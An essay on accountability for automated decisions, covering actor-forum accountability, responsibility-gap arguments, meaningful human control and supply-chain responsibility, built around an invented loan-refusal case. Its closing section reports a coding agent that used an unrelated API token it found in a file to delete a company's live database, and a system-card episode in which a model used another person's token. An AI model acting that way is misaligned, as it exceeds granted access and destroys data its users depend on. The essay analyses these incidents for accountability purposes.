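# Accountability for AI decisions: who answers for an automated action, and what records make an answer possible

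## What it means to answer for an automated decision

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who has to explain what an automated system did, who may question the explanation, and who bears the consequences if it fails. These systems refuse loans, screen job applicants, delete databases and send messages. The subject draws on public administration, law, moral philosophy and computer science. These fields use the same few words in different senses, so much of the literature tries to clarify what they mean.

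The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the modern idea to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned. Today citizens call the authorities to account instead, but accountability still depends on records.

When a clerk refuses a loan, the applicant can ask the clerk why. Automation can remove that option, because an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, for example by querying databases or sending messages) can carry a case from application to refusal without any person deciding it. Banks are moving towards this kind of automation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 54% of firms are at least piloting AI credit-risk modelling. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon,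 summarises a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved past the pilot stage. Neither figure measures how many loans agents refuse on their own, so the case below is realistic, though perhaps not yet typical. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

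### A loan refusal, step by step

In this invented example, a software company called Ostrand is the developer. It built a lending agent and supplies it to banks. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the provider. Larkfield Bank is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own business. Joan Pryce, a loan officer at Larkfield, supervises the agent. Daniel Moss wants a loan to replace his van.

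1. Moss applies on the bank's website, giving his name, date of birth, address and income.
2. The agent searches the bank's database of credit histories for "Daniel Moss" and retrieves a record. The record belongs to another man of the same name, with a different date of birth, who defaulted on two loans.
3. The agent passes the record and the stated income to a scoring tool, which estimates how likely the borrower is to repay. The score comes back below the bank's cut-off.
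4. The agent writes a refusal letter that cites a poor repayment history, and sends it in the bank's name. Pryce can open any file and reverse any refusal. She sees this one in a list, with its score, and does not open it.

Moss has never missed a payment.

Something similar happened long before lending agents existed. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and the report from the credit bureau TransUnion included an alert that his name matched one on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car. The US Supreme Court describes these events in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), and the *Los Angeles Times* reports in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021) that 8,185 people had such false alerts in their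 files. In November 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), that matching by name alone was inadequate. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025.

### The actor and the forum

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition of accountability has proved useful elsewhere. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. In the loan case, the actor might be Pryce or Larkfield, and the forum might be Pryce's manager, a regulator or a court.

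Giving an account usually involves three stages. First, Larkfield has to inform the forum by providing the file, the score and the reason. The forum then questions Larkfield, for example about why the agent accepted a record on the basis of a name. Finally, the forum passes judgment, which may lead to a fine, an order to reconsider or bad publicity. The process can stop at any stage, and it stops after the first if a refusal letter gives a reason but no address for replies.

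Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications of large language models, builds on Bovens's account and finds that the studies address enforcement and redress less often than any other aspect of accountability.

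Whether anyone is accountable depends on the choice of forum. Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Larkfield's agent could easily be in the same position, with daily reports going to management and none to Moss. Moss can complain, but without a court, a regulator or an ombudsman he has little power to make the bank reply or to impose anything on it.

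Sources disagree about whether the agent itself can be the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the test to AI and finds that people too often cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Lechterman discusses, think software can be accountable in a thin sense, because people can modify or delete it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues instead that the records are about machines, but the party that answers must be a moral agent, which he says can be a corporation. Kroll's view fits the loan case better, because even if the agent answered all of Moss's questions, deleting it would not compensate him or change the status of his application. Philosophers also dispute whether any human then meets the conditions for blame, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

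### Four neighbouring terms

The terms are confusing partly because people use them in different settings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites one scheme in which liability is the legal term, answerability the organisational term and responsibility the professional term. The differences matter because a company can satisfy one of these demands and fail another.

Responsibility means that an act or outcome properly belongs to someone, for praise, blame or duty. According to Lechterman, Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers, holds that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it. A dog owner, for example, may have to answer for a bite without having done anything wrong. Other philosophers hold that nobody can be accountable for a thing without first being responsible for it. The two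 sides seem to be addressing different questions, since these philosophers mostly ask when blame is fair and Nissenbaum asks who can be made to reply. On Bovens's definition, Larkfield has to explain the refusal before anyone knows whose fault it was.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in June 1996 after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into its flight. The direct cost was about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, and no individual or team bore it directly. The European Space Agency was still clearly liable for the loss, even though it was unclear who should have caught the error.

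Transparency lets people see how a system works, but it does not ensure accountability. Kroll points out that the rule of a lottery is completely transparent, yet an operator who runs the draw on a computer can run it a million times in private and publish the run in which a friend wins. The general reason, according to Bovens, is that openness does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If Larkfield published its whole scoring formula, that would not help Moss learn about the other Daniel Moss.

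A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge what it did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose log shows a call to a database but omits both the query and the data that came back, so an auditor cannot tell what happened. The paper concludes that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That is right under its own definition of accountability, which is being able to establish whether the system complied and who was responsible. It is a little too strong under Bovens's definition, because a regulator could still penalise Larkfield for having no usable log. Auditability is also not sufficient for accountability because, as Kroll notes, records that people ignore do little for it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) draws on Bovens to say that a record supports accountability where it helps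 an actor give an account to a forum.

### Why a good average is no answer to Moss

Kroll distinguishes two senses in which a system can be correct. It can follow its specification, or it can fit the norms of the setting where people use it. Suppose Larkfield's contract allows the scoring tool to be wrong in 2% of cases, and tests confirm that figure. Over 10,000 applications, the tool gets 200 wrong and still meets its specification. If one of those 200 is a creditworthy applicant who was refused, it is true that the tool performed as specified, but that does not justify the refusal.

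The single figure also conceals which way the errors fall. Say that 9,000 of the 10,000 applicants would repay and 1,000 would default. If all 200 errors are refusals of good borrowers, the bank refuses 1,200 people, and the share of those refusals that are mistaken is

$$\frac{200}{1000+200}\approx 16.7\%,$$

or one in six. If all 200 errors are loans to people who default, the bank refuses no good borrower at all. The error rate is 2% either way. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, makes the general point in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance that it has had under review since June 2025. Overall accuracy is not a particularly useful measure, in its view, and organisations should look at the two kinds of error separately, according to the harm each does.

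In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that a rule's high accuracy does not justify presuming that it suits the person at hand. Standard methods of training and testing a model work with averages, so when people differ from one another, there will always be some whom the rule does not fit. Nobody can list those people in advance; a lender who could would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that a decision-maker should take care in proportion to the possible harm and, where the risk of harm is high, start by presuming that the person is an exception. Individual review is expensive, and they accept that nobody can evaluate every automated decision this way, so they ask for only a cursory look at low-risk decisions. They do not require the rule to be free of errors, or the applicant to prove that it made one.

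Moss has a stronger complaint than someone who was a statistical exception. The scoring tool may have made no mistake, since it received the record of another man who had defaulted on two loans and rated that man a poor risk. The ICO distinguishes the accuracy of data about a person from how often a system's predictions are right. A test of the tool on correctly matched records would not have counted this refusal among the 2%. The error was also not hard to foresee or detect. The dates of birth on the application and in the record differed, so comparing them would have caught it.

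### Finding the party, then the facts

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), published by the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, was an early proposal for making sure that somebody answers for automated decisions. Under its principle of accountability, people should create and operate autonomous systems so as to provide "an unambiguous rationale" for decisions. This is not enough on its own, because a rationale can be unambiguous and still false, as "poor repayment history" is for Moss. A more useful recommendation under the same principle calls for registration and record-keeping, so that anyone who needs to can find out who is legally responsible for a given system. Developers and operators would register the system's main features, such as its intended use and training data.

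Such a register could take Moss from his letter to Larkfield, and perhaps on to Ostrand. It would work only where the law has already settled which of them answers, and IEEE separately urges legislatures and courts to clarify that before deployment where they can. A register of systems also contains nothing about single actions. Nobody could learn from it which record the agent fetched on the morning of the refusal. For that, an inquiry needs evidence from the run itself, and it has five questions to put to it:

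- What happened? The inquiry needs the sequence from application to letter, including the record that came back from the search, and grounds for believing that nobody has altered the evidence since.
- Who set it in motion? Moss applied, Larkfield put the agent to work on applications, and Pryce supervised it. The letter bears only the bank's name.
- What caused the refusal? The low score came directly before it, but the score followed from the wrong record, and the agent took the wrong record because it searched by name.
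- Did anyone break a rule? If Larkfield requires a match on both name and date of birth, the answer depends on whether the log holds the dates. Nian and colleagues allow for three verdicts: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks a field and nobody can decide.
- Who must put it right? The party at fault and the party able to supply the remedy may be different. Ostrand may have written the faulty search, but only Larkfield can reopen the application.

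## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

Since 2004, a number of philosophers have argued that no one is responsible for some acts of some machines. In such a responsibility gap, a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. If they are right, an inquiry may be looking for a responsible party who does not exist. The dispute is mainly about blame rather than who has to explain the harm or pay for it.

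### Matthias's argument

The phrase goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with the usual division of blame between a machine's maker and its user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. The same rule applies to simple products like candles. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

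Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. He leaves the third step below largely implicit, but the argument needs it:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning that they can freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The maker and the user of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular acts, because it changes its own rules while it works.
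3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. So for some of these acts no one is responsible.

Most of the paper defends the second step. A conventional programmer writes every statement of a program and can find and fix any mistake in it. The programmer of a neural network can inspect only a large table of numbers and has to infer from tests what the network has learned. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, often in the place where people use it, so its designer has to permit mistakes. Software agents also act out of their designer's sight, so the designer may hear of a fault much later. Better engineering would not remove this independence, which Lechterman observes is much of what makes the technology valuable.

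In one of Matthias's examples, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer replies that the elevator had adjusted itself to the building's traffic and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait. Matthias accepts the reply. He also accepts that accidents without culprits are nothing new. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. But he worries that such cases will multiply. Society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

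The refusal of Moss's application may not be an example. If Ostrand's programmers told the agent to search by name only, that is an ordinary design flaw, and Matthias would hold the manufacturer responsible for it. A harder version of the case would test the argument more fairly. Suppose the agent composes its own searches and, for reasons nobody can explain, left out the date of birth once in every 1,000 searches in Ostrand's tests and again on the morning of Moss's application.

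### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not through a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow considers who else could be charged. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Sparrow thinks charging the aircraft itself makes no sense, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

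Sparrow adds that the gap matters because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Without that, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead cannot learn who decided on the killing or why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. The army could name the commanding officer as responsible, but then it might punish the officer for something the officer could not control.

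Lending has no such strict rule, so a bank does not act wrongly merely because it cannot name a culprit for one refusal. But Sparrow also argues that human approval does not remove the problem, and this applies directly to Larkfield. A fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on the computer's judgement, and Pryce relies on the agent's score in the same way.

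Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates two problems that Matthias treats as one. A compensation gap arises when a robot harms someone and nobody has to pay under the usual rules about fault. Lawmakers can close that gap with social insurance or with strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of blame. A retribution gap, which is harder to close, arises when people want a guilty party punished but nobody deserves the punishment. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off, and others in which people matched the punishment to how blameworthy someone was. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will more often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

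Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution could be untroubled by this, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He worries about what people do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They may lose trust in the courts or pick a scapegoat. A refused van loan will not cause public unrest, but Pryce could easily become a scapegoat as the last person involved with the file. A firm might also steer blame towards the machine. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had. He finds this most worrying where the firm deserves the blame.

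### Releasing something nobody can predict

The control premise looks much weaker if people can be responsible for choosing a method whose outcome they cannot control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot control how the coin lands, but chose the method knowing it was random and so cannot blame the coin. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but was able to decide whether to drink. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think it is equally fair to blame a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon, or a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

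Larkfield had this kind of control. It decided to let the agent refuse people, and it could have required a second check of the date of birth. Matthias argues that human supervision is sometimes impossible, for example where a machine diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area with no pathologist. Supervision was possible at the bank, because comparing two dates takes a few seconds and requires no machine learning.

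Matthias anticipates the objection in a footnote. He allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. Blame for selling an elevator is indeed different from blame for one half-hour wait, but the difference may not help his argument. People blame a drunk driver for the crash as well as for driving drunk, because the risk of such a crash is what makes driving drunk wrong.

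Sparrow considers the analogy with artillery, where the officer who orders the firing is responsible if shells land off target. He accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence what it does without determining it. He admits that the nature of this freedom must remain "somewhat mysterious". That is a serious weakness, since the distinction between the shell and the robot depends on it. If the officer knows that one strike in a hundred will kill the wrong people, it is hard to see why the officer's blame should depend on whether the cause is wind or software. Himmelreich makes a related objection in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He thinks the argument rests on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm.

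Danaher has a better reply. He argues that people may be to blame, but too little for the harm done. Large teams build these systems, so each member's share of the blame may be slight even when the harm is a death. He also thinks it would be unfair to make up the difference by calling every release of an autonomous machine reckless, since nobody treats the makers of other useful devices that way. This seems right, but then the argument shows only that blame can fall short of the harm, not that no one is responsible.

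### Foreseeing a kind of error

Nobody at Larkfield could have known that Daniel Moss would receive another man's record. The bank could still have known that somebody probably would. Take the harder version of the case, in which the agent leaves out the date of birth once in 1,000 searches, and suppose that one applicant in 20 shares a name with someone who has defaulted. If the two are unrelated, and the agent picks the defaulter's record whenever both happen, the chance of a wrong record is 1 in 20,000 for each application. Over 40,000 applications the bank should expect two such cases, and the chance of at least one is

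$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{20000}\right)^{40000}\approx 86\%.$$

Matthias writes in a footnote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. This is correct as a reply to the victim. A similar statistic would not excuse the bank's refusal either, but it can count against the bank because it shows what Larkfield knew, or could have worked out, when it put the agent to work.

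The main difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe the error. Fair blame needs a description more specific than "the agent will sometimes be wrong", which is foreseeable for any system, but less specific than "the agent will confuse these two men on this morning", which no one could foresee. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery, and then runs into a child. Its maker may never have thought of galloping, but anyone who sells a robot that changes its own gait, for use in homes with small children, can foresee a collision.

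Some failures will be of a kind that a careful maker would not have thought of, and the knowledge premise holds for those. Danaher expects more of them as engineers assemble robots from existing packages of code and release them among other complicated systems. But the premise does not hold when an agent confuses two people with the same name, because lenders and credit bureaus knew about that error long before they had agents.

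### Blaming the machine

Sparrow defends the third premise, which Matthias does not. He argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can imagine punishing it. They could dock its wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and an army that wanted robots to spare its soldiers would have gained nothing, because it would have to mourn the robots as well. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that autonomous robots leave nobody to punish.

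Sparrow's conclusion seems safe for the lending agent. But his test makes suffering necessary for responsibility, and companies do not suffer either. By that test, Larkfield cannot be responsible in its own right, yet people blame banks all the time. Danaher reports that fining banks does not satisfy the public, and that there were loud calls to punish individual bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. One could conclude that a company's guilt is only the guilt of the people in it. Or one could drop the test and follow Kroll, who thinks a corporation can be the party that answers. Sparrow would then have missed a candidate, because he never asks whether the army itself might be responsible.

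### Is there a gap at all?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies by whether they doubt that gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or treat them as a problem. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that they exist because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology as it has to other things. Someone who believes the gap exists can reply that flexible practices are not always fair. People could adapt by agreeing to blame Pryce, which is the scapegoating that Danaher fears.

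Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there will be responsibility gaps but deny that they are a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is the very point in dispute, and a standard of technical feasibility leaves the decision to the engineers. The objection has some force for a new kind of agent that fails in unfamiliar ways, but much less for matching names, where a careful lender already knows what to check.

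Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that pessimists have to explain more clearly when gaps occur and why anybody should mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give two reasons to mind. If the people who design and run a system can always find a legitimate excuse, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. These reasons do not show that every gap is bad, because they are claims about consequences, and other incentives could produce the same care. Danaher himself later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some gaps are welcome because a machine can relieve people of choices in which every option requires a moral sacrifice. Refusing Moss was not a choice of that kind, because there was a right record and the agent did not fetch it.

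Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, a "blank check". If Larkfield's head of lending did this, Moss would have a named person to hold responsible, and the head of lending might be more careful. It is doubtful that the arrangement would make the blame fair. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. The verdict still strikes many people as unjust. Someone who agreed to take the blame would have less cause to complain than Yamashita, but might still have done nothing wrong.

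More recent writers question the terms of the debate. Kiener (2025) argues that the problem is the large number of agents who are responsible when AI causes harm. That describes Moss's case rather well. Someone at Ostrand accepted the test results, someone at Larkfield decided to do without a second check, and Pryce did not open the file. The remaining task is to divide the blame among them, an old difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands.

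Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the dispute repeats an older one about the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think resentment is appropriate because a person is already responsible, having met certain conditions. On that view, a gap can exist however people feel. Others think responsibility consists in the practice of resenting and excusing one another, which leaves room for the practice to change. If Oimann and Tollon are right, no discovery about learning machines will settle whether there are gaps, because the two sides disagree about what responsibility is.

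### Four gaps, and what records can do about them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too narrowly on blame and overlooked other kinds of responsibility that can be missing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps and hold that systems that don't learn can also produce them. The examples here extend the loan case.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who fairly deserves blame | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the faulty search |
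| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what they did and why | Pryce cannot tell Moss why the bank refused him |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | A state-owned lender cannot explain a refusal because its contractor keeps the system secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Ostrand's engineers regard wrongful refusals as the bank's problem |

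Records could help most with the two accountability gaps. If the log contains the agent's query and the record it retrieved, Pryce can give Moss a true explanation in a few minutes, even though nobody understands the model's inner workings. A public lender's log also has to reach the forum. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases from American states in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in systems that allocate welfare benefits. A log held by a contractor does not help in such cases unless the agency has a right to it.

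Records could strengthen or weaken the case that someone is culpable. A test report that mentions the missing dates of birth and is signed by a manager defeats the excuse that nobody knew. But a complete record might show that everyone took reasonable care, which would confirm the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people may come to understand a complex system only after the event. That understanding explains the refusal without showing that anyone could have foreseen it.

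Active responsibility depends least on records, since it concerns what people notice and care about before something goes wrong. A document that names the person who must check for wrongful refusals prevents them from saying they didn't know it was their job, but it cannot give them the time, skill or motivation to do it.

### Meaningful human control

Matthias's dilemma was whether to give up the machines or the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hope to keep both through "meaningful human control", a phrase from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments used it to demand that humans remain in control of decisions to kill, but they didn't say exactly what control meant. The two philosophers argue that having a human in the process is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has a causal effect but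 little control. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. Applied to the search for Moss's record, it has two parts:

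- If the record belonged to the applicant, the agent would use it.
- If the record did not belong to the applicant, the agent would not use it.

An agent that searches by name passes the first part but fails the second. It may still do well in trials. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies but turned out to be relying on snow in the background. Searching by name is similar, because it finds the right record as long as no two people in the test share a name. The harder version of the agent, which errs once in 1,000 searches, may pass because the condition does not require perfection, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

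It is harder to say whose reasons the system should track. Larkfield wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, so an agent that turns away a reliable customer fails by the bank's own standard. But if the bank knew about the mistaken refusals and accepted them because checking cost more, the agent would be tracking Larkfield's reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war; the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that "reasons" can mean the considerations that actually move people or the ones that ought to, and Moss would presumably prefer the second reading.

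The condition also widens the search for responsible people. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state authorities' wish to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities share some of the blame.

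Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

This could easily happen with the lending agent. An engineer at Ostrand knows that the agent sometimes searches by name alone, but assumes that the bank checks identities before it refuses anyone. Pryce knows that she answers for refusals, but she was told in training that the agent always compares dates of birth. Both are conscientious, but neither satisfies the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

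Their own account suggests a way to trace responsibility further back, as with the drunk driver. Users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. If Ostrand left the missing dates out of its documentation, it is partly responsible for the gap between the engineer and Pryce. If the documentation mentioned them and Larkfield never passed it on to her, the bank bears more of the responsibility. To decide between these, an inquiry has to find out who told whom what before the agent went into use.

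## How responsibility spreads across staff, reviewers and suppliers

Ostrand's engineers, Larkfield's managers and Pryce could each have prevented the refusal of Moss's application, and each can truthfully point to the other two.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. Larkfield's head of lending may never have heard of the agent's search function, and if everyone at the bank is equally to blame, nobody has much reason to act differently next time.

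Thompson prefers to judge people individually, using a causal test (whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome) and a volitional test (whether they acted knowingly and freely). Officials may dispute the first by claiming that the outcome would have happened anyway, or the second by claiming that they didn't know about it or had no choice.

The causal test for responsibility has to be whether a person contributed to an outcome, not whether it would have happened without them. Suppose three managers at Larkfield vote on whether to launch the agent without a second check, and all three vote yes. Two votes would have been enough, so each manager can truthfully say that the agent would have gone live without theirs. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all three, and nobody would be responsible for a unanimous decision.

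The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody has enough knowledge and control. With many hands, several people have some knowledge and some control, and the difficulty is finding out how much each had and dividing the blame accordingly. The two problems can look the same from outside, because people who each knew half of the problem will all say that nobody could have known. But an organisation can address the problem of many hands in advance. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, proposes that it appoint specific people to oversee how its parts fit together and hold them responsible for correcting the structure. At Larkfield, such a person would have had to find out whether anybody at either company was checking identities.

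Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six accidents between 1985 and 1987. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues examined how these barriers apply to machine learning. Larkfield's contract with its supplier illustrates the second barrier. Once both sides have agreed to a 2% error rate, it is easy to treat each error as part of the agreement instead of something a person could have fixed.

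### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Finding out who did what is harder when the work is split between companies. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that one product may depend on services from many firms, each of which can see only a short way along the chain. They call the limit of what a firm can see the accountability horizon. Larkfield knows that Ostrand built its agent, but it may not know whose language model Ostrand rents or what faults that model's maker has found. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document these relationships.

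An incident in April 2026 is unusually informative because companies at two points in the supply chain published accounts of it. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Cursor is made by a company of the same name and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

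In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the agent deleted the company's live customer database. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the database and the backups stored with it. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

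Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took about 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap in the data remained, but that claim probably comes from Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

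Four companies had made choices that mattered:

- PocketOS chose the agent, gave it written safety rules and kept the token in a file that it could read. Crane says the company had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could delete anything. He blamed Cursor and Railway, and told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."
- Railway designed the tokens, the delete command and the backups. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced a 48-hour delay for the API as well.
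- Cursor decided when its agent had to ask for permission. Cursor's *Agent Security*, a page of its documentation, explains that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, although users can turn this off. Reading files does not need approval, and Cursor later documented that this default extends to files outside the project folder. The Deep Dive found no public statement from the company about the incident.
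- Anthropic trained the model. In February 2026 Anthropic had published a system card, a long report on the model's tests, which described a similar episode. Someone had asked the model to submit a code change, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a token, found one that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. The company had not responded to a request for comment when Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* went online.

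Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies on Railway's behalf that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project or environment, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be partly right. A token confined to the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume. But the project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit only where they work, not what they can do there. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so PocketOS might have needed a token with production access anyway, and that token might also have been able to delete the volume.

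It matters more whether anyone at PocketOS approved the command. Under Cursor's default settings, someone should have seen it and clicked to accept it. Crane complains that Railway required no confirmation, but he does not say whether Cursor did. If someone approved the command, human review failed. If PocketOS had turned approvals off, it had accepted a risk that Cursor warned about. If the agent ran the command despite settings that required approval, much more of the blame belongs to Cursor.

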